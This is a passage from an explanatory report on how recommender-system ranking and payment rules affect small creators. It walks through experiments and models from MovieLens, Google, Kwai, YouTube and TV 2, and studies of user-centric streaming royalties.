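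Both amounts are small next to the $7 billion that Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. The $10.09 million covers only one year's new songs. Counting all the additional releases since 2000 raises it to $43 million, or 0.6 percent of that spending.

Uploading a video costs almost nothing, but a feed that never shows it can keep it from audiences much as a high release cost would. If videos' success is as hard to predict as songs', much of the value of showing small creators' work comes from a few successes that nobody could have identified in advance. The boost that Hu and colleagues studied fits this pattern, since a few breakout successes dominated the gains in followers. But the music estimates can't be transferred to video, where viewers pay nothing and have far more to choose from.

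### What a recommendation tells people

New items can succeed only if people are willing to try them. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommendation does more than bring an item to someone's attention. The study used MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them, so it has no financial reason to favour particular titles.

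For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site recommended the films in the first group. It never recommended those in the second, but it surveyed users about how much they expected to like them. It did neither for the third. The researchers then recorded what users watched over six months.

| How the site treated the films | Share that users watched |
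|---|---|
| Neither recommended them nor asked about them | 1.2% |
| Asked about them in surveys | 1.4% |
| Recommended them | 3.0% |

A reminder that a film existed had a small effect, and a recommendation had a much larger one. Recommendations also raised the share of films that users looked up details about, from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while the surveys did not. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction, but it changed little when they were already sure.

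These results suggest that recommendations are most informative for unfamiliar films, since most people already know something about a hit. A feed that mostly recommends hits would lose much of that benefit. But the benefit depends on how good the predictions are. If a platform underestimates a small creator because it has little data, its recommendations will pass that error on to viewers.

The researchers also found that people used a film they had watched to judge similar ones, but a recommendation alone did not affect how they judged similar films. Someone who might enjoy a whole genre may therefore have to watch one example before becoming interested in others. MovieLens users visit the site for advice, so they may trust it more than people trust a video feed. Advance information also matters less when the next video starts automatically.

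### When a niche creator leaves

A feed can also harm viewers by driving away creators they like. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three creators and 210 viewers. The table shows how well each creator suits each group of viewers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Viewers | Creator 1, broad appeal | Creator 2, niche | Creator 3, poor quality |
|---|---|---|---|
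| Group A (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group B (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group C (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each viewer sees one creator. The best short-run choice is to show Creator 1 to groups A and B and Creator 2 to group C, which gives everyone a match of 0.9. But Creator 2 then gets only 10 of the 210 exposures, a share of about 0.05. In the model, creators are likely to leave if their share is below 0.1, and at this level Creator 2 has less than a 1 percent chance of staying. Once Creator 2 leaves, group C's best match is Creator 1, at 0.2.

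Creator 2 needs 21 exposures to reach a share of 0.1. The way to provide them with the smallest total loss is to show Creator 2 to 11 people in group B, who each lose 0.5.

| Situation | Exposures for Creators 1, 2 and 3 | Total match for all 210 viewers | Match for group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best short-run choice | 200, 10, 0 | 189 | 0.9 |
| After Creators 2 and 3 leave | 210, –, – | 182 | 0.2 |
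| Creator 2 gets a tenth of exposure | 189, 21, 0 | 183.5 | 0.9 |
| Every creator gets at least a tenth | 168, 21, 21 | 164.6 | 0.9 |

Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share keeps Creator 2 on the platform but also forces 21 people to watch Creator 3, whose videos they don't want. Viewers as a whole are then worse off than if the platform had let Creator 2 leave.

De Pasquale and colleagues show that a minimum based on relevance avoids this problem. Across all viewers, the match scores add up to 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3. If the platform guarantees 0.36 exposures per point, Creator 2 gets about 21 and Creator 3 gets less than one. But the platform would have to know who likes Creator 2, and it usually has the least data on small creators. The researchers add that Creator 3 may still be worth keeping if they alone offer a particular viewpoint or would improve with support.

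Even the targeted minimum raises the total only from 182 to 183.5, and that assumes Creator 2 is certain to stay. In the model's formula, a creator with a share of exactly 0.1 has an even chance of staying. Raising that chance to about 95 percent takes 27 exposures and lowers the total to 180.5, less than if Creator 2 had left. Whether Creator 2 is worth keeping then depends on how much weight one gives to group C, whose match would fall by more than three-quarters if Creator 2 left.

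Keeping a niche that can almost support a creator requires a much smaller loss than keeping a very small one. If group C had 18 people instead of 10, the platform would need to redirect only four people from group B, at a total loss of 2, to prevent a loss of 12.6.

### Planning for the next period

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, studied how a platform could account for creators leaving. In one example, six viewers watch three creators, and a creator who gets fewer than two viewers in a period leaves. Two of the viewers are almost indifferent between two of the creators.

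With one choice of numbers for that example, giving everyone their favourite creator produces a total benefit of 10.2 in the first period. One creator has only one viewer and leaves, so the total falls to 8.2 in every later period. If the platform instead moves the two nearly indifferent viewers to their second choice, all three creators stay and the total is 9.8 in every period. Over two periods, this adds up to 19.6, compared with 18.4 under the short-sighted rule.

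In larger simulations where some topics were popular and others were niche, the short-sighted rule left an average of 34 creators on the platform, while planning ahead left 42. Planning ahead also reduced the average mismatch between viewers and what they saw by about 40 percent. In simulations based on film ratings and Twitter data, planning ahead again kept more creators and raised average welfare, although some of the best-served viewers lost out.

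Planning kept more creators when viewers cared less about each additional recommendation. It kept about 34 when every recommendation in a period was worth as much as the first, and about 47 when each was worth a tenth of the one before. This could matter on short-video platforms, where someone may see hundreds of videos a day and one slightly worse match makes little difference to them.

The model leaves out new creators, who on a large platform might soon replace those who leave. It also assumes that the platform knows viewers' tastes and that creators leave as soon as their audience falls below a fixed level. Snap's test provides little support for a sharp cut-off, since creators who lost almost half their viewing time posted only slightly less.

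### When better matching means fewer videos

Creators may also stay but post less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who each keep to one subject and decide how many videos to make. Views depend on the number of videos and how well they match viewers' tastes. The researchers prove that when all viewers have the same tastes, more precise matching always makes viewers more satisfied in the short run, but beyond a certain point it reduces the total number of videos.

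Suppose two creators compete for 100 views, and each video takes as much effort as one view is worth to its creator. Viewers get a value of 1 from watching one creator, who is a perfect match, and 0.5 from watching the other. If the creators post equally often, the feed picks the better match with probability p. In equilibrium, each creator makes 100 × p × (1 − p) videos.

| How often the feed picks the better match | Average match for viewers | Videos made by both creators |
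|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 50 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 42 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 2 |

When the feed is very precise, neither creator has much reason to post more, because it hardly changes who gets the views. Adding randomness makes extra videos worthwhile again. As in the exposure game by Hron and colleagues, this randomness only spreads views and gives the platform no information.

Yao and colleagues then simulated 1,000 viewers and 200 creators. The best amount of randomness raised a combined measure of satisfaction and output by more than 20 percent compared with almost exact matching. The best policy gave more randomness to less selective viewers, who lose little from a less precise match.

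The 20 percent is not a gain in viewers' welfare, because the researchers count each video as worth half a point whether or not anyone needs it. That may be reasonable for a subject with few creators, but large video platforms already receive a huge number of uploads, and the extra ones in the Platform V experiment were no more popular than usual. Their model also rules out changes of subject or quality, even though in Hron and colleagues' model precise feeds encouraged creators to find niches.

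### Creators as investments

Platforms have their own reason to think ahead, because a small creator with a growing audience can bring in money later. Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, model a platform that earns money from adverts now and from followers' subscriptions or tips in the future. In the simpler version of the model, the platform gives the next view to whichever creator has the highest value of

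ρ × [1 + (pr / δ) × ρ × (1 − S/m)]

Here ρ (rho) is the creator's ability to turn views into money and followers, S is their number of followers and m is the most they could have. The term pr/δ combines how easily viewers become followers (p), how much each follower pays (r) and how heavily the platform discounts future income (δ, delta). The value falls as creators gain followers, because they have fewer potential followers left to gain.

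Suppose pr/δ is 2, and a star with ρ = 2 and a newcomer with ρ = 1.5 both start without followers. The star's value is 10 and the newcomer's is 6, so the platform shows only the star at first. Once the star has half of their potential followers, their value falls to 6, and the platform begins to divide views between the two. The star eventually gains all of their potential followers, and their value falls to 2. The newcomer's value falls to 2 when they have about 89 percent of their potential followers, so they stop gaining followers there.

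A third creator with ρ = 0.7 would have a value of at most 1.68, so the platform would never show them. The cut-off for ρ in this example is about 0.78, or 39 percent of the star's ability. If the platform discounted the future twice as heavily, the cut-off would rise to 1, or half of the star's ability.

The researchers call such a platform a selective gatekeeper. The most able creator gets a full audience, others above the cut-off grow to a limit, and the rest get nothing. This is less extreme than a market in which one star takes everything. If followers attract more followers by word of mouth, the platform may also temporarily give all its views to a less valuable creator to start that growth.

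In the model's numerical examples, the best policy earned 10 to 25 percent more than always showing the most able creator. Short-sighted ranking could therefore harm platforms as well as small creators. But the model maximises revenue, not viewers' enjoyment, and a creator loved by a small group may still fall below the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the platform knows each creator's ability and that this ability never changes. Aguiar and Waldfogel's results suggest that a platform can't know ability in advance. A strict cut-off based on early estimates would permanently exclude some future stars.

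### How long the experiments last

These models predict losses that build up over many months or years. The experiments that could test them are much shorter.

| Change tested | Length |
|---|---|
| Platform V hid some of its stars | 8 days |
| A Chinese platform boosted celebrity clips | 8 days, with effects measured for 8 weeks afterwards |
| An Asian platform hid half of small creators' videos | 11 days |
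| The same platform boosted small creators | 15 days |
| Netflix kept some subscribers on an old recommender | 60 days |
| MovieLens recommended randomly chosen films | 6 months |

Creators may keep posting for months before giving up, and viewers may take even longer to notice that a subject they like has disappeared. Zeng and colleagues followed the videos from the Platform V experiment for two years, but their data show the lasting effects of a brief change, which may be very different from those of a permanent one.

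Running the usual tests for longer wouldn't solve the problem either. Most platforms assign groups of viewers to different ranking rules, but all the groups draw on the same creators. If one rule drives a gardening creator away, the creator disappears from both groups' feeds. Both groups are then equally worse off, so the test would show no harm however long it ran.

An experiment that gives each ranking rule its own creators, as in Snap's split, would reveal such losses. But the platform would have to show viewers a smaller choice of posts for months or years to learn whether its ranking drives away creators they would miss.

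## Which changes to ranking help small creators, and what do they cost?

A platform can favour little-seen videos by adding to their scores, reserving places for them, correcting the predictions that rank them low, or finding viewers for them before anybody opens the app. Each method gives a small creator a place that would otherwise go to a video with a higher score. How much viewers lose depends on how much better the other video would have been.

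### An exposure bonus for five videos

Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, treat exposure as a scarce resource to divide among creators. They assume that an extra view is worth more to a creator with ten views than to one with 10 million. Their algorithm therefore gives a bonus to items that have had little exposure and sorts all items by the new total. A simple version of such a bonus is

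score = predicted minutes of viewing + 20 / √(exposures so far)

| Video | Predicted minutes if seen | Exposures so far | Bonus | Score | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 5.02 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4.6 | 40,000 | 0.10 | 4.70 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4.4 | 40,000 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4.2 | 400 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 100 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5 | 5 |

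Suppose every viewer sees the first video, 80 percent reach the second, and 60, 40 and 20 percent reach the third, fourth and fifth. Without the bonus, the average viewer should watch for 5.0 + 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 13.40 minutes. With the bonus, the new order reduces this to 13.12 minutes, a loss of 2.1 percent, but raises the share of viewers who see D from 40 to 100 percent.

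The loss depends heavily on the size of the bonus.

| Bonus | Order | Viewers who see D | Viewers who see E | Predicted minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A B C D E | 40% | 20% | 13.40 | – |
| 10 / √exposures | A D B C E | 80% | 20% | 13.28 | 0.9% |
| 20 / √exposures | D A B C E | 100% | 20% | 13.12 | 2.1% |
| 40 / √exposures | D E A B C | 100% | 80% | 11.52 | 14.0% |

Doubling D's exposure reduces viewing by less than 1 percent, because D is nearly as good as the videos it overtakes. The loss becomes large only when the bonus is big enough to lift E, which people don't much want to watch.

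These losses are predictions, and the prediction for D is based on only 400 exposures. If people who see D actually watch for 5.2 minutes, the second-strongest bonus raises viewing by about a third of a minute. If they watch for 3.2 minutes, it lowers viewing by almost a minute. Either way, the platform soon has a better estimate of D's appeal.

A minimum-exposure rule might require the platform to show every video to at least 40 percent of viewers. The platform loses the least viewing if it keeps A and B in the first two places and rotates C, D and E through the other three. Predicted viewing then falls by 3.6 percent, to 12.92 minutes. D gains nothing because it already reached 40 percent of viewers. Only E benefits, like the poor-quality creator in De Pasquale and colleagues' example.

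Do and Usunier compared the two approaches in simulations with music data. Both reduced inequality, but enforcing strict limits on each producer's exposure made recommendations much worse for users, while the bonus made them only slightly worse. The simulations treat users' behaviour as fixed, so they can't show whether listeners would come to like the music that the bonus brought them.

### Reserved places for new videos

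Google tested a form of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Value of Exploration*). It reserved some places in the feed for videos that were either recent or had received few positive reactions, and the usual system filled the rest. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for the reserved places and had to compete for the others.

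They ran this as a split test like Snap's and counted only reactions that a video received after it graduated, so the reserved places couldn't directly inflate the results. The number of videos that got more than 100 such reactions within a week rose by 119 percent, and the number with more than 1,000 rose by 59 percent. Over three months, the numbers passing 10,000, 1 million and 10 million reactions each rose by about 50 percent. The gap between the two groups widened over time because creators in the group with reserved places went on to make more videos that did well.

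Exploration therefore found future hits as well as modest successes. But the number of videos rose by about the same proportion at every level from 10,000 upwards, so the distribution of success among these videos kept nearly the same shape. A measure of skew would barely change, although many more videos had a chance to succeed. The test also counted videos rather than creators, so some of the gains may have gone to new uploads by famous creators.

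Su and colleagues then tested whether viewers benefit from a larger supply of successful videos. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. This reduced the number of daily users predicted, based on surveys, to be satisfied. The drop grew over time and with the share of videos hidden.

Su and colleagues infer from this that adding successful videos would make viewers more satisfied. This is reasonable, but hiding videos at random also removes people's favourites, and viewers may value new videos less than existing ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may hold only for a certain range of catalogue sizes and that the benefit may level off.

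Engineers have to decide how many places to reserve. Su and colleagues also tested a method that explores more when the system knows less about a video. An ordinary ranker sorts videos by the predicted chance that the viewer will finish them. Their method estimates a range of plausible values for that chance, draws a random number from each video's range, and sorts by the numbers drawn.

Suppose the system predicts that a viewer has a 50 percent chance of finishing an established video, with a standard error of 1 point, and a 45 percent chance of finishing a new one, with a standard error of 10 points. A ranker that sorts by these estimates always puts the established video first. If the ranker instead sorts by a random draw from a normal distribution around each estimate, the new video comes first about 31 percent of the time. If further views leave its estimate at 45 percent but cut the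 standard error to 2 points, that falls to about 1 percent, so the exploration fades automatically.

In a six-week test, this method raised positive reactions to fresh videos by about 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. Su and colleagues suspect that the method helped people discover new interests, and that people who watch short videos like fresh material. So exploration doesn't always reduce engagement in the short run, although they note that it often does.

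### Finding viewers for each new video

Kwai, a short-video app run by the Chinese company Kuaishou, turned the usual procedure around. An ordinary recommender starts with a viewer and looks for videos, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, describe a system called DualRec that starts with a video and looks for viewers. It works as follows:

1. Once a day, a model uses each person's recent activity to predict who will open the app the next day.
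2. When a creator uploads a video, the system picks candidates from these people. It uses a two-tower model like Instagram's, and it also looks for people who liked similar videos and people who resemble those who liked this one.
3. A second model predicts whether each candidate will like, comment, share, follow the creator, visit the creator's profile or watch a reasonable part of the video. The system combines the predictions into a score and divides it by how often the person normally reacts, so that people who like everything don't end up on every list.
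4. The system assigns the video to the 200 best candidates. A person who already has ten assigned videos becomes unavailable for others.
5. When one of these people opens the app, the assigned videos compete with the usual candidates, with a bonus added to their scores.

The score in step 3 gives more weight to likes and comments than an ordinary feed does, and less to watch time, because creators can see their likes and comments but not their watch time. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, creators are more likely to post again after they receive likes and comments.

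The first and fourth steps address the risk that viewers won't turn up, which ordinary recommenders don't face. The activity model raised the share of chosen viewers who came the next day from 49 to 82 percent. Without the limit of ten, the system assigned more than 10,000 videos to some people and none to many others.

The limit also restricts how many creators the system can help. Kwai's creators upload more than 4 million videos a day, and giving each video 200 viewers would take more than 800 million assignments. Kwai has more than 100 million users, about 30 percent of whom visit on a given day. With exactly 100 million users, the limit would allow 300 million assignments a day, or 10 per visitor, which is enough for 1.5 million videos.

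Kuaishou gave DualRec 2 percent of exposures and compared it with a system that already boosted new videos. It split both viewers and creators into test groups, as Google did, and tested five versions in turn, each for seven days against the one before. The first version raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 exposures by 11.7 percent and the number reaching 10,000 by 8.4 percent. If the gains from all five versions multiply, the totals are about 26 and 25 percent. DualRec shows each video to at most 200 viewers, so the ordinary recommender must have provided most of the exposure that took videos past these thresholds.

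In a separate 21-day test, the number of creators posting on a given day rose gradually and ended 2.9 percent higher. Uploads rose by similarly small amounts after larger increases in exposure on Snap and in the temporary boost that Hu and colleagues studied. The 21-day test counted active creators rather than videos, so it is better evidence that exposure keeps people posting.

Any harm to viewers is harder to judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues required that DualRec not reduce daily users or watch time, and they report that neither fell, but they publish no figures for either. DualRec helps new videos, but they don't break down the results by creator size, so it's unclear how much of the gain went to people with few followers.

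### YouTube's correction for familiarity

People tend to give higher ratings to videos from channels they already watch. A model trained on those ratings predicts that they will like more of the same, and unfamiliar creators get fewer chances. Ren and colleagues, all at Google, developed a correction that YouTube now uses in its recommendations. It divides a video's predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the viewer:

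corrected score = predicted rating / average predicted rating at that level of familiarity

Suppose predictions average 0.80 for channels that a viewer watches often and 0.50 for channels they have never watched. A video from a favourite channel with a prediction of 0.84 scores 0.84/0.80 = 1.05. One from an unknown channel with a prediction of 0.60 scores 0.60/0.50 = 1.20 and moves ahead, because its prediction is well above the average for unfamiliar channels. YouTube measures familiarity by signals including how often and how recently someone has watched a channel. To estimate the average prediction for a given level of familiarity, it either averages the predictions for similar cases or trains a small neural network. The corrected score goes into the final ranking formula with other signals.

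Some of the preference for familiar channels is presumably real, and the division removes that part along with the bias. A viewer who wants tonight's episode from a favourite channel could be worse off. But in YouTube's test, overall watch time rose by 0.05 percent, while the share of it going to familiar content fell by 0.63 percentage points and the share going to content new to the viewer rose by 0.83 points.

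Emerging creators gained much less, with exposure rising by 0.03 percent, or three more exposures for every 10,000. The margins of error that Ren and colleagues printed for this figure and the other three don't contain the estimates themselves, so there must be a mistake in the table. The margins for four rival methods in the same test are about 0.02 or 0.03 points on either side, which suggests the gain for emerging creators is hard to distinguish from zero.

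The rival methods did no better for emerging creators. One raised the share of viewing that went to new content by 0.86 points, slightly more than YouTube's correction, but their exposure fell by 0.02 percent. Content that is new to a viewer can still come from a popular creator. For example, recommending the biggest gardening channel to a football fan counts as adding novelty.

*The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a field experiment to study how diverse recommendations affect what people consume, not which creators get the views. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports an experiment in six countries on Pinterest, where people discover and save images. When Pinterest balanced the skin tones in its suggestions, engagement with previously under-represented content rose by 15 percent and overall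 activity didn't change. The under-represented group isn't defined by audience size, but the result suggests that platforms can sometimes deliberately shift attention with almost no loss of overall activity.

### Matching each viewer's taste for hits

Calibrated popularity matches the mix of popular and less popular items in each person's recommendations to the mix in their history, since some people like hits more than others do. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), the dissertation that proposed this version of the method, gives the example of someone whose history is 20 percent hits, 40 percent moderately popular items and 40 percent long-tail items. A calibrated list of five for that person has one hit, two moderately popular items and two long-tail items.

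Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, used this method on the film service of TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster. For each viewer, the algorithm looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch

Relevance is how well the films suit the viewer, according to the existing recommender. Mismatch is the difference between the mix of popular and less popular films in the list and the mix in the viewer's history. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much mismatch matters, and TV 2 used 0.9.

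For the viewer above, suppose that relevance also runs from 0 to 1. The existing system suggests a list of four hits and one moderately popular film. The list has a relevance of 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.36, so it scores 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.36, or about −0.24. A list with the right mix and a relevance of 0.6 scores 0.06 and replaces it. At this weight, even a list of irrelevant films with the right mix would beat the original, since it would score 0.

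The team, from the University of Bergen, the University of Klagenfurt and TV 2, first tried the usual research definition of hits, the top 20 percent of films. Most viewers then counted as fans of hits, and recommendations changed for fewer than 30 percent of the test group. The team therefore narrowed the definition. From December 2022 to March 2023, half of the active users received one of three versions, while the other half kept the existing recommender.

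| Version | Change in click-through rate | Different films shown (existing system → new) | Different films watched (existing system → new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as hits | +1.25% | 3,038 → 2,682 | 2,545 → 2,884 |
| Top 2.5% count as hits | −4.18% | 2,860 → 2,242 | 2,540 → 2,954 |
| Less popular films chosen at random | +2.25% | 2,625 → 2,542 | 2,492 → 2,960 |

The first two changes in click-through rate (the share of recommendations shown that people click on) are only marginally significant. The third is the most surprising, because that version of the algorithm ignored relevance when it chose the less popular films. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people were curious about films they hadn't seen before. If so, the effect might fade over time, and each version ran for only four or five weeks.

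The test group watched 13 to 19 percent more distinct films, although the recommendations showed them fewer. They watched more films than the recommendations contained, so they must have found some elsewhere on the service, and the recommendations can't explain the whole increase. The researchers think the test group may have found something to watch without scrolling as far. The results don't show how much viewing moved from hits to less popular films, which would be the most direct measure of success.

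The University of Bergen's *PhD Candidate's Study on AI Bias Gains Wide Recognition* presents the experiment as a success that reduced popularity bias and kept viewers engaged. That fits the first version better than the second, which lost 4 percent of clicks because of a small change in the definition of a hit. Other evidence suggests listeners can tolerate less popular items. According to da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a study of music listeners by Ungruh and colleagues found that different levels of popularity made no significant difference to satisfaction.

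Calibration helps small creators reach people who already watch small creators, but it is limited because it relies on viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. Someone whose feed has always consisted of hits will keep getting hits.

### Comparing creators in pairs

Jaoua and colleagues tried to prevent early luck from deciding who becomes popular. In their model, all viewers agree on which creators are better, and they follow a new creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. The platform divides viewers into equal groups and shows each group a different pair of creators, one after the other. Every pair appears in both orders, so no creator benefits from coming first.

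Suppose creators A, B and C are listed from best to worst, and six viewers each see two of them in turn, with one viewer for each ordered pair: AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. Everyone follows the first creator they see, which gives each creator two followers. In the second round, viewers follow the new creator only if it is better than the first, so the viewers who saw BA and CA also follow A, and the one who saw CB also follows B. A now has four followers, B three and C two, which matches their order of quality after only two recommendations per viewer.

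Jaoua and colleagues simulated platforms with 100 creators and measured how often the outcome was fair to each one. The outcome was fair to the tenth-best creator, for example, if that creator was among the ten most followed. With the pairs, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80 percent of runs. With popularity ranking or random recommendations alone, the worst-treated creator got one in 57 or 58 percent of runs. Viewers found good creators about as quickly with the pairs as without them.

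The method needs many viewers if their choices are unreliable. Suppose p is the probability that a viewer's decision reflects the creators' true quality. Jaoua and colleagues show that the better creator in a pair comes out ahead at least 95 percent of the time if the number of viewers per ordered pair is at least

20(1 − p)(3 + 4p²) / [p(2p − 1)²]

Comparing one ordered pair of creators takes 22 viewers when p = 0.9 and 1,480 when p = 0.6. With 100 creators there are 9,900 ordered pairs, which would take about 218,000 viewers in the first case and 14.7 million in the second. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of creators, so a platform with millions of creators could only compare small groups of them.

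The benefit also disappears once a platform has built up some ratings. Jaoua and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 film-noir titles from MovieLens, starting from real ratings. The pairs did better than the alternatives only if less than about 5 percent of the historical ratings were already in place. Above that, popularity ranking gave fairer results, and the pairs hurt lower-quality films most. An early lead can be impossible to overcome in this model, because someone who already follows the best creator will never follow the second best. If everyone follows the best and the third best, the second best can't catch up with the third, whatever the platform recommends.

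Real viewers follow many creators and have different tastes, so success on a real platform is probably less permanent than in the model. But the model supports giving newcomers a fair trial when they start, because a correction is much less effective once followers have gone elsewhere. Jaoua and colleagues suggest comparing creators among new users, who have no history to distort their choices.

### Do the corrections last?

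A re-ranking rule might work for a month and then lose its effect as the recommender trains on the resulting data. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 study by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, simulated this cycle about 50 times with four datasets on films, music and consumer products. In each round, the recommender gave every user a list of 30 items, each user picked one at random and rated it, and the recommender trained on the new ratings.

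In one simulation study, almost all of the eight personalised algorithms concentrated choices on fewer items over time when left uncorrected. The study then applied two corrections to the recommendation lists, calibration and xQuAD, which favours long-tail items. On a dense set of film ratings (about 96 per user), both reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but the difference was noticeable only at strengths of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a much sparser set, the effects were often small.

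Here "lasting" means that a correction kept working while the platform kept applying it in every round. The simulation doesn't show that a platform could correct its feed for a year, stop, and keep the benefit. The weak results on sparse data suggest that corrections may work poorly on video platforms, where each person has seen a tiny fraction of the catalogue. Holzleitner and colleagues also removed items with very few ratings at the start and added no new ones, so the simulation leaves out the smallest creators and all newcomers.

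Users' tastes and the items stayed fixed in the simulation, but creators in particular do respond to ranking. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, prove that in a model where recommendations change both what users like and what creators make, the system always becomes polarised. A correction that works on a fixed set of videos may therefore work less well once creators adjust to it.

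### Why a platform might decline

The drawbacks of helping small creators show up quickly in the metrics that platforms watch most closely. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, watch time rose when the platform hid half of small creators' videos. A manager who saw that result could reasonably conclude that small creators reduce viewing, but would have no comparable figure for the value of the future stars among them.

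An ordinary experiment would not measure the gain from trying out newcomers. If a newcomer on trial becomes a hit, the recommender shows the hit to both groups of viewers, so the comparison captures only what viewers lose from the trials. A split test like Google's would measure the gain, but viewers would bear the kind of loss that Snap measured.

Some of the benefit of testing newcomers also goes to other platforms. Creators can usually post the same video on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and one who finds an audience on one platform can invite it to another. Suppose a platform gives up 1 percent of its viewing this year to test newcomers, and the creators it discovers go on to add 1.5 percent. The trials increase viewing overall, but if the added viewing is spread equally over three platforms, the one that ran the trials gets back only 0.5 percent. Each company then does better by waiting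 for a rival to find successful newcomers.

A platform gets back more of its investment if the creators it helps stay and post more, so Kwai's 2.9 percent increase in active creators matters commercially. The effect on posting is also the benefit that a company can observe within weeks. Platforms have less reason to help creators who post for fun and never build an audience, since helping them brings in few viewers and little advertising.

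These incentives help explain which changes platforms adopt. Kwai required that viewers' activity not fall, and YouTube's correction kept overall watch time stable. A rule that must not reduce viewing can move attention only between videos that viewers like about equally, as the smallest bonus did in the five-video example. Such a rule can be worth having, but it will not redistribute much. Without a legal duty or a change in its own income, a platform has little reason to choose a stronger rule, even if viewers would eventually be better off.

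## What can payment rules, law and collective action change?

A platform that won't give up much viewing to help small creators could still pay them differently, and governments, rival platforms and fans can put pressure on it. The evidence is strongest for changes to payment, because researchers can recalculate a year of royalties under a different rule without changing anyone's feed.

### Two listeners and two artists

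The main alternative to pooled royalties is user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money among only the artists that this subscriber played.

Suppose Ana and Ben each add $10 a month to the royalty pool. Ana plays 900 tracks, all by a star. Ben plays 100, of which 90 are by a small band and 10 by the star. With pooled payment, the band gets $1.80 of the $20, because it has 90 of the 1,000 plays. With user-centric payment, it gets 90 percent of Ben's $10, or $9. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) describes another rule, which splits each listener's money equally among the artists they played, regardless of play counts. Under that rule, the band gets $5.

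The result reverses if the artists swap audiences, so that Ana plays only the band and Ben mostly plays the star.

| Payment rule | Band's income if its main fan is Ben, the light listener | Band's income if its main fan is Ana, the heavy listener |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $1.80 | $18.20 |
| User-centric | $9 | $11 |
| Equal split among artists played | $5 | $15 |

Pooled payment favours artists whose fans listen a lot (*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, 2023), and those artists can be large or small. A switch to user-centric payment helps small artists only if their fans listen less than average.

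### Ten euros a year

*Impacts du passage à l'UCPS par les services de musique en ligne* (2021), a study by France's national music centre (CNM) with the consultancy Deloitte, recalculated the 2019 royalties from all of Deezer's paying subscribers in France.

| Artists, ranked by popularity | Share of royalties, pooled | Share, user-centric | Change | Average change per artist per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
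| Top 10 | 9.3% | 7.7% | −17.2% | −€457,422 |
| 11 to 100 | 21.6% | 21.8% | +1.3% | +€9,005 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 36.4% | 37.2% | +2.2% | +€2,511 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 25.0% | 25.1% | +0.5% | +€39 |
| Below 10,000 | 7.7% | 8.1% | +5.2% | Under €10 |

The euro amounts come from applying Deezer's percentages to the whole French audio subscription market, about €286 million, and artists share these amounts with labels and distributors. A sample of 100,000 Spotify users gave similar percentages, with a loss of 12.5 percent for the top ten artists and a gain of 4.6 percent for those below 10,000th place.

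Under user-centric payment, the artists below 10,000th place would gain about €1.2 million in total, a quarter of what the top ten would lose. If each would gain less than €10, there must be more than 115,000 of them. Adami, a French performers' rights society, concluded in its 2021 statement *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* that user-centric payment clearly doesn't improve artists' pay.

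User-centric payment would move much more money between genres. Heavy listeners made up 31 percent of Deezer's subscribers but determined where 69 percent of royalties went, and the rule would cut that share to 31 percent. Royalties would fall by 21 percent for rap and 19 percent for hip hop, and rise by 13 percent for rock and 24 percent for classical music. Unknown rappers could therefore lose money, even though the reform is meant to help unknown artists. Tracks that had been online for more than 18 months would also gain, receiving 52.1 percent of royalties instead of 48.9 percent.

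Rap's current advantage comes partly from its short songs. Universität Hamburg's *A win for hip hop, a bust for classical music* (2022) explains that genres with short songs benefit most from pooled payment because services count plays. An hour of listening produces 20 plays of three-minute songs but only five of twelve-minute pieces. User-centric payment only partly corrects this because it usually still divides each listener's money according to plays.

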